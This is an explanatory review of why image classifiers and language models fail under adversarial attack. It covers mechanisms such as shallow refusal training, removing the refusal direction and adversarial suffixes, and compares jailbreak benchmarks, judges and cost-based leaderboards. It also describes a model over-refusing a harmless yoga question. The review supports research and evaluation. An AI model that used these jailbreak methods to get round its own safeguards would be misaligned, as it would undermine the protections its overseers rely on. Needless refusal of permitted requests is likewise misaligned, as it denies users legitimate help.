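A score of 1, which means a 73% probability for the correct label, falls to −0.93, or 28%. If all the weights are equally large, a typical random pattern of the same size shifts the score by only about 0.035, or 1/55 as much.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that this near-linearity explains adversarial examples, since the attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. When the attack could change each input value by at most 0.1, it fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 87% of test images.

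*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces that meet at kinks. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a photograph and its attacked version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more kinks than a path in a random direction, which rules out the strict version. But a network's output can still change almost linearly along a path with many slight kinks, so the adding-up of small changes may still be part of the explanation.

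### Patterns that people cannot see

Linearity explains how an attack can succeed, but it explains little about what the perturbation contains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that perturbations contain real information about the wrong label, in a form that people don't notice.

They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

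average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The 10,000 weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are an example, because together they predict the label almost perfectly until an attacker shifts them all slightly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

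The main experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels. To a person, nearly all of them look mislabelled.
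5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network would learn nothing useful about cats. These were its accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
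| Altered, with each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most striking result. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible content will learn to call dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. Guessing would give only 10%, so the network must have learned something true about cats from faint patterns on pictures of other things. This version also counters the objection that the perturbations might have carried a little visible information about the new label, because the visible content pointed to the wrong answer.

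Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images they had altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on that network. This fits their explanation of transfer, which is that separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data.

They acknowledged that their explanation doesn't cover every attack. Another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, had constructed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such attacks adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned the broader claim, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from non-robust features alone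 if they were as useful as ordinary ones. The experiment still shows that some perturbations carry information about the label, but it is less certain how much of a typical attack depends on that information.

### Rare errors that are always nearby

Another explanation does not depend on a particular flaw in the network or the data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task. A network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space, so each point was a list of 500 numbers.

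They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors on the test points. A gradient search restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. In 500 dimensions, a point's height above it is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a network gets 1% of the sphere wrong and those errors are as far from everything else as possible, in a cap around one pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so most points are only about 0.10 from an error. For an error rate e in n dimensions, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error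 is roughly

z(e) / √n

where z(e) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability e. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises z from 2.33 to 4.75, and the distance from 0.10 to 0.21. A network that makes ten thousand times fewer errors is therefore only about twice as robust. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

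Adversarial examples were still avoidable in this task, since a simpler network suited to spheres learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. But when the researchers started that network from a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and errors on rare cases appeared within 1,000 steps.

Photographs are far more structured than random points on a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

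### Features that share directions

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store information. Researchers often treat a concept inside a network as a direction in its activations. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because few concepts are present at once. When the network checks for concept j, it gets

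strength of j + sum over other concepts of (strength × overlap with j)

Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with j by 0.1. If three of them are fully present, they add only 0.3. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as if j were fully present. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but the small changes are to concepts instead of pixels. The changes would look like noise to a person because the concepts are unrelated.

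Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, attacked images activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Adversarially trained versions of the network also appeared to have less superposition, although Gorton and Lewis could measure this only indirectly. They could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

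Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used toy networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. Projected gradient descent found almost the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features separate, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

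The researchers varied how strongly the features in the training data were correlated, which affects how a network arranges them. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

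The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced image classifiers to pass everything through a narrow layer before choosing a label. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between the overlaps of class directions and the effects of attacks was 0.89. With ten dimensions, enough for every class to have its own, it was 0.16. The two-dimensional network also classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly. The researchers concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

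### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The leading explanations of jailbreaks focus on refusal training, which image classifiers don't have. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changes how a reply begins.

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 50% and 60% before refusal training, so the model gives the full reply 30% of the time. If training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.06%, and the model looks safe. But if someone can get the opening some other way, the model will still complete the reply 60% of the time.

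To see whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with versions that had no refusal training. On harmful replies, the next-token probabilities of the two versions of each model differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The versions without refusal training also became much safer when the researchers started their replies with a refusal. Llama 2 without refusal training gave harmful answers to 69% of requests, but only 2% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

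Qi and colleagues think this happens because people don't write example replies that start explaining how to make a bomb and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening from which training could teach it to recover.

They then trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples of exactly this kind, in which a reply starts out harmful and breaks off into a refusal. These are the success rates of several attacks on the same 330 requests:

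| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the software samples tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training nearly stopped the attacks that supply the opening of the response, as the explanation predicts. But it only halved the success rate of suffixes, even though the suffix search also aims for an agreeable opening. Suffixes may therefore do more than change the first few words. An attacker who knew about the training could also search for a longer opening.

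Among readable prompts, the shallow-refusal explanation fits those that tell the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, but it fits long conversations less well. DeRTa trains the model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start, yet human testers got past it on most requests. If shallow refusals were the main reason the testers' methods worked, DeRTa should have done better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply into the middle of harmful replies. The model's activations at that point clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, increasingly so further into the reply. The model therefore still has the information it needs to stop, but doesn't use it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow, so the problem isn't limited to the models of 2024.

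### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at what happens inside the model before it starts to reply. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones and subtracted one average from the other. This gave several candidate directions, from different layers and positions, and they kept the one that controlled refusals best. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is any activation, they could delete the direction with

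x − (x · r) r

For example, if r is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Deleting this direction made all 13 open models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters, stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Deleting the direction hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

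The researchers then examined a suffix that jailbroke a small Qwen model. On harmful requests, the model's activations normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and a random suffix of the same length didn't change this. The successful suffix brought the activations close to those for harmless requests. It did so partly by drawing attention away from the request, so that the components that contributed most to the refusal direction took less of their information from the harmful instruction and more from the suffix. The researchers examined only one suffix on one model, so the result doesn't establish how most suffixes work.

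Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, other researchers have found families of directions that control refusal and have separated the direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

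On this view, a chat model contains something like a classifier with two labels, comply and refuse, and a suffix is an attack on that classifier. This is the closest link between suffixes and perturbed photographs, because an image classifier also assigns labels by comparing activations with a direction for each class.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that people often summarise as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has a non-zero chance of showing. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

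P = α · P(bad) + (1 − α) · P(good)

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. Refusal training makes α small. But a language model adjusts its predictions to the text so far, and each sentence that is more typical of the bad part shifts weight towards it. If each sentence adds β to the logarithm of the odds, the two parts become equally likely after about

log((1 − α) / α) / β sentences

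With α at one in a thousand and β at 1, the attacker needs 7 sentences to reach equal odds, and 14 raise the bad part's share to 99.9%. If training cuts α to one in a million, reaching equal odds takes 14 sentences. As with the spheres, failures become much rarer but only slightly harder to reach.

The requirement of non-zero probability excludes almost nothing, because language models give nearly every possible text some chance of appearing. The theorem's most important assumption, which the usual summary omits, is that the bad part stays distinguishable from the good part by at least β per sentence, however long the text gets. A model that treats a page of villainous dialogue as fiction to analyse, and not as evidence about its own character, might not meet this condition. The prompt may also have to be longer than the model can accept.

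The theorem describes long runs of examples better than any other jailbreak, because the attack in the theorem also works by accumulating text in the style the attacker wants. The fit is still rough. In a mixture of two parts, the loss on the harmful reply would fall in a nearly straight line and then level off, but Anil and colleagues measured a power law. The theorem gives no reason to expect a string of 20 meaningless tokens to work, because nothing about such a string is typical of a badly behaved speaker.

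### What the image explanations predict about jailbreaks

Linearity is a poor explanation of adversarial suffixes. If the effects of changing individual tokens roughly added up, the gradient would reliably indicate the best swap, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient would not have to check so many. A suffix that redirects attention also does something other than add up many small effects. Linearity is a better explanation when the attacker can make small changes to embeddings, activations or an uploaded picture, where gradient attacks are easy. It fails almost completely for readable prompts. Reversing Wei and colleagues' rules about the wording of refusals changed the rules' meaning far more than their vocabulary, and the attack stopped working.

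The non-robust features hypothesis predicts that suffixes contain patterns that correlate with agreeable replies but mean nothing to people. In *AutoPrompt*, a nonsensical prompt outperformed one written by a person, which suggests that such strings can carry real information. The hypothesis also predicts that these suffixes will transfer between models with similar training data. The strong transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 fits this prediction, but results overall are inconsistent. Some suffixes may exploit features that models share, while others exploit the quirks of one model, as with image perturbations.

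People can see the patterns in readable prompts, so these patterns are not non-robust features in the original sense. If the prompts worked through brittle patterns in English wording, translating them should stop them from working. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that an attack called Logic produced unsafe replies from GPT-4o 44% to 65% of the time in ten languages, compared with 3% to 8% for plain requests, so this attack evidently works through meaning. The rate for a second attack ranged from 5% in Turkish to 82% in Bengali, so wording and language matter more for some attacks than for others.

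A looser version of the idea does extend to readable prompts, if it is used to explain the refusal instead of the attack. A model can learn to refuse partly in response to familiar wording, which disappears when someone writes in Base64 or Zulu. Such cues are useful and brittle, like Ilyas and colleagues' features, although anyone can see them. This explanation is close to mismatched generalisation, and it doesn't account for persuasion or role play in plain English, where the cues are still present.

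The geometric explanation predicts that a model can pass every random test and still fail on inputs an attacker can reach. Language models do fail this way, on both suffixes and readable prompts. Claude v1.3, for example, refused all of Wei and colleagues' plain requests but could still be jailbroken. However, the proof requires a known distribution of inputs and a measure of distance, and prompts have no natural version of either. The geometric explanation can't predict which prompts will work, so it is more useful as a warning about testing than as an explanation of jailbreaks.

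Superposition seems the best candidate for a shared cause of adversarial photographs and suffixes. Language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that one version of Llama 3 chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 activations. A suffix of unrelated word fragments could slightly activate many concepts that together cancel the refusal direction, which would explain why it looks like nonsense. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppresses this direction, but every explanation that involves the direction predicts that. They did not test whether interference between unrelated concepts caused the suppression, and the shift in attention might be enough by itself.

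Superposition adds little to the explanation of readable jailbreak prompts. A story about a chemist activates concepts such as fiction and expertise, which are directly relevant to whether a request seems acceptable, so they can affect the model's decision without any accidental overlap between features.

### What transfer adds

In all the main explanations of image attacks, attacks transfer between models because the models have something in common, whether similar weights, the same features in the data or the same arrangement of directions. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, and sampled ten replies to each prompt.

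To measure how similar two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly (its neighbours), then compared the two lists. The score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

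The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer wasn't weak between any pair of very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity isn't the only factor.

The researchers also deliberately made models more similar by training one on another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, without using any of its replies to harmful ones. In one case the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbours to 59). Jailbreaks that worked on the trained model then transferred better to the model it had imitated, both for the existing collection of prompts and for suffixes that the researchers computed afterwards. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but the training also copied the other model's style and habits, so similar representations may not have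 been the only cause.

Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit a deep flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The evidence for this is stronger for suffixes than for readable prompts. Two models that both understand a role play will represent it similarly and may both go along with it, without either representation being flawed. The study pooled its 33 jailbreak methods when it compared models, so it can't show whether similar representations matter as much for readable prompts as for suffixes.

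Differences in representation may also help explain why image jailbreaks almost never transfer between language models, while perturbations often transfer between image classifiers trained on similar photographs.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The experiment with mislabelled photographs has a natural text version. For each request in a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, researchers could choose at random whether to compute a suffix that makes a chat model comply or one that makes it refuse. The search for suffixes would have to exclude openly relevant words such as "bomb". They would then train a second model, which has had no refusal training, to predict "comply" or "refuse" from the altered requests. The content of the original request would not help predict the label, because the label was chosen at random.

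The test would use ordinary requests without suffixes. If the second model predicted "refuse" more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, the suffixes must have contained real signs of harm and harmlessness, and the non-robust features explanation would extend to text. If it did no better than chance, the suffixes would look more like bugs in the first model.

Testing the superposition explanation requires a different method, measuring what happens inside the model. Researchers could calculate in advance which unrelated concepts overlap most with the refusal direction, then check whether successful suffixes activate those concepts more than failed suffixes of the same length do. They could run the same check on role-play and persuasion prompts. If interference appeared for suffixes but not for readable prompts, computed jailbreaks would share a cause with perturbed photographs,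 and most handwritten jailbreaks would need a separate explanation.

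## Robustness leaderboards and jailbreak benchmarks

Developers need to know whether a defence works even when nobody can explain the weakness it is meant to fix. By 2020, image researchers had agreed on a way to score defences, and from 2024 some of the same people tried to build an equivalent for jailbreaks. They could copy the layout of the image leaderboards, but jailbreak research lacked the strong standard attack and the exact definition of an error that those leaderboards had relied on.

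### A standard attack for images

Before 2020, each group that proposed an image defence picked its own attack and settings. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning:

- Projected gradient descent on the ordinary loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
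- The same search on a different loss, which a network can't disable by inflating its scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps each change that helps.

A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss deals with a simple form of gradient masking. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but its probability for the top label gets so close to 1 that software rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another:

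−(score of correct label − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 5 and the next two labels score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

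### What RobustBench left out

Later in 2020, Croce, Hein and several colleagues used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard called RobustBench. Its best-known table compares classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 8/255 for every classifier.

The leaderboard's organisers excluded three kinds of defence: those with gradients that are almost always zero, those that add randomness when classifying an image, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. All three can mask gradients, so testing them fairly requires an adaptive attack. The rules may exclude a good defence, but without them a defence could rank highly by making AutoAttack fail without making the model more robust.

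If someone finds a better attack on a listed classifier, the organisers can record the lower accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. They also flag entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. A listed score is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy. Anyone can verify a lower score by checking that no pixel value in the attacked images changed by more than 8/255 and that the classifier mislabels them. The test has stayed the same, so the slow rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reflects better classifiers.

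### Copying the design for jailbreaks

Language models had many safety tests but no shared one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024.

Five people who had worked on RobustBench, including Croce, were among the twelve who created JailbreakBench that year. They kept the idea of an open leaderboard with fixed rules, but had to replace most of its parts:

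| | RobustBench (CIFAR-10) | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 labelled photographs | 100 harmful requests in ten categories |
| Limit on the attacker | 8/255 in L∞ | None on the size of a change |
| Attack | AutoAttack, computed afresh for each classifier | Stored prompts from several attacks |
| Error | Wrong label | A reply that a judge model considers harmful |
| Check on ordinary use | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 100 harmless requests on similar topics |

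The benchmark's list of requests defines what the models should refuse, much as correct labels defined the right answers for photographs. The stored prompts let others replay an attack exactly, which was often impossible before because many researchers had withheld the prompts from their papers.

Including harmless requests in a benchmark identifies models that score well by refusing too much. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests into one score, giving more weight to refusing harmful ones. A single score makes models easier to rank, but the ranking depends partly on the weights.

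A commercial chatbot would fail RobustBench's entry rules because its replies usually involve some randomness and outsiders can't compute its gradients. JailbreakBench removed the randomness by having models always output the most likely token. This makes scores easier to reproduce, but users normally get randomly sampled replies.

### How well judges agree with people

The JailbreakBench team compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 exchanges. A search for refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed about 90% of the time. The team chose Llama, whose weights are public, so that no company could change the judge without notice.

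*HarmBench*, also from 2024, was designed to compare automated attacks. It covers 510 harmful behaviours, some involving images or copyrighted text. Its first results compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own judge. They also fixed the length of replies, because changing it could shift the success rate by up to 30 percentage points.

The HarmBench judge's labels matched human labels about 93% of the time on HarmBench's own validation replies, but 78% on JailbreakBench's 300 exchanges. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the replies being judged, and a figure from one benchmark may not apply to another.

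Souly and colleagues (2024) objected to yes-or-no verdicts in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, because many judges count a useless answer as a success if the model doesn't refuse. StrongREJECT asks a judge model whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is zero for a refusal, and otherwise

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

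A vague reply rated 1 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.25, but a yes-or-no judge might count it as a full success. Graded scores suit jailbreaks better than yes-or-no judgments, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, and the judge may lack the chemistry knowledge to detect the error.

### One model, several success rates

Suppose that a model under attack gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, independently on each try. Judge A misses 23.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. Judge B misses 16.4% and wrongly flags 37.9%. These are the error rates that two benchmarks published in 2026 measured for their own judges. The reported success rate for a single reply is

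10% × (1 − share missed) + 90% × share wrongly flagged

| Replies per request | True rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 9.7% | 42.5% |
| Any of ten | 65% | 64% | 99.6% |

Judge A's estimate is close to the true success rate here partly because its false alarms nearly cancel out the harmful replies it misses. If the model never gave a harmful reply, Judge A would still report a success rate of 2.3% with one reply and 21% with ten, because every extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. When an attack keeps trying until the judge labels a reply harmful, some of its recorded successes will therefore be false alarms.

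The jump from 10% to 65% also depends on all requests being equally easy to jailbreak. If the attack always worked on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, the success rate after ten tries would still be 10%. A one-try success rate is therefore compatible with a wide range of ten-try rates.

The type of attack can also change the ranking. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes a test in which 15 closed models ranked differently against single prompts than against longer conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations.

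### How benchmarks go out of date

RobustBench computes new attacks for each classifier, so publishing its method does little harm. A stored jailbreak is much easier to block than a newly computed attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. A low success rate for an old prompt may therefore only mean that the company has seen that prompt.

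Public judges create a similar problem, since developers can tune a model to score well with the judge without making its replies safer. Scores for closed models also go out of date when companies update the models, and even open models can become unavailable for testing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, selected ten models but could test only eight because the hosting service changed which models it offered.

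### MLCommons and private tests

MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for its tests of AI hardware. For its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. They share the rewritten prompts and the names of the attacks only with authorised reviewers.

The judge first checks for a refusal and decodes the reply if necessary. It then gives separate scores for whether the reply treats the harm as acceptable and whether it would help someone cause it. For most categories, a reply that gets the top score on either scale counts as unsafe.

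Jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. The increase was largest for violent crime, from 1.6% to 16.7%. Role play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encodings, small alterations to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules.

Three large models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given replies that the judge couldn't decode. This ambiguity has no real equivalent on RobustBench, where an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

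Judge B's error rates in the example above come from this benchmark. Maple and colleagues measured them on 859 human-labelled replies, most labelled by only one person. The rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless replies would report at least that share as unsafe even if every reply were harmless, twice the rate that Maple and colleagues found. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the results.

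The benchmark also can't yet show progress over time. In an earlier version, jailbreaks reduced the share of safe replies by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The company collects new attacks through public contests, which had produced 8.5 million conversations by December 2026. The tracker's test of safeguards against chemical weapons covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

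If repeated attempts are independent, the success rate after ten attempts would, based on these figures, be between 5.7% and 44% for Gemini and between 1.4% and 13% for GPT. The ranges overlap, so the model that looks safer after one attempt might not be safer after ten. Because the test items are private, outsiders also can't check a result the way they can check an attacked photograph.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

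FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by what it costs to find a reliable jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fake policies, personas and encodings, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose.

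To save money, they tried each combination on 8 requests per subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tested the survivors on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a subject if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. These are the results for the four newest models, with the cost calculated from the random search:

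| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by tester | Average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The first two prices are the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That calculation is impossible when the search finds none, so Timm and colleagues estimated a minimum price. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that work is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to pay for a long search. The minimum is the same for every model and subject where the search found none, including Grok and Gemini on biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of a particular model's safeguards.

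Judge A's error rates come from this leaderboard. The leaderboard's judge agreed with people on 89% of 600 replies but missed nearly a quarter of the harmful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. The search probably missed some universal jailbreaks as a result, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 63 and none.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the assumed attacker. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24 on cyberattacks, its cheapest subject. The technical report also has a more careful estimate, which gives near-identical jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. That estimate is $206 for an attacker who screens out weak combinations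 early and $954 for one who tests every combination in full. On the $206 measure, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. The announcement also claims that a $58 attack worked in every subject, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok on biology.

The order of the models was more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and they found no price for the other two. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because these take too much computation to run at this scale. A high price on this leaderboard is good evidence that a model will resist someone who combines known tricks, but weaker evidence that it will resist someone who patiently searches for a new one.

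### Counting computation instead of dollars

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation, in arithmetic operations, an attack uses before it has succeeded on half of the requests. It uses this measure because, if one model complies on the first try and another on the tenth, an attack allowed ten tries has a 100% success rate against both, although the second takes far more effort to break.

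Attacking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took about 400 trillion operations with Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 23 trillion with handwritten templates. Within ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded on 73% of requests and the templates on 94%. An attacker would therefore have little reason to use the gradient attack on this model.

The choice of attack could also reverse a ranking. These are the success rates for a Qwen3 model before and after extra safety training:

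| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

Anyone who had tested only with the gradient attack would have concluded that the safety training made the model easier to attack. Measuring computation doesn't remove the problem, since the gradient attack also needed less computation after the training, while the other two needed more. Someone still has to decide which attack matters before giving a single computation figure for a model.

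Counting an attack's operations avoids differences in hardware and prices, but it makes large models look safer than they are. The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation in each run rather than from more tries. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot doesn't pay for those operations directly and may pay only a flat monthly fee.

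### Whether cost is a better unit

For a company that wants to keep dangerous information from most people, the effort a jailbreak takes is a better measure than its success rate. A success rate depends on an arbitrary number of tries, while the effort required shows how much the safeguards can withstand. Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers this way, and no jailbreak defence has made success impossible. Measuring effort also captures the benefit of a defence that makes attacks rarer without stopping them all.

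But most attackers don't pay the cost of finding a jailbreak, because they can copy a published one until the company blocks it. Neither dollars nor operations include the risk of losing an account or the tester's skill. The tester found six times as many jailbreaks for Grok as the random search did, from half as many combinations. The dollar figures are best read as a ranking of models against one toolkit, and success rates are still more useful for comparing two defences under the same attack.

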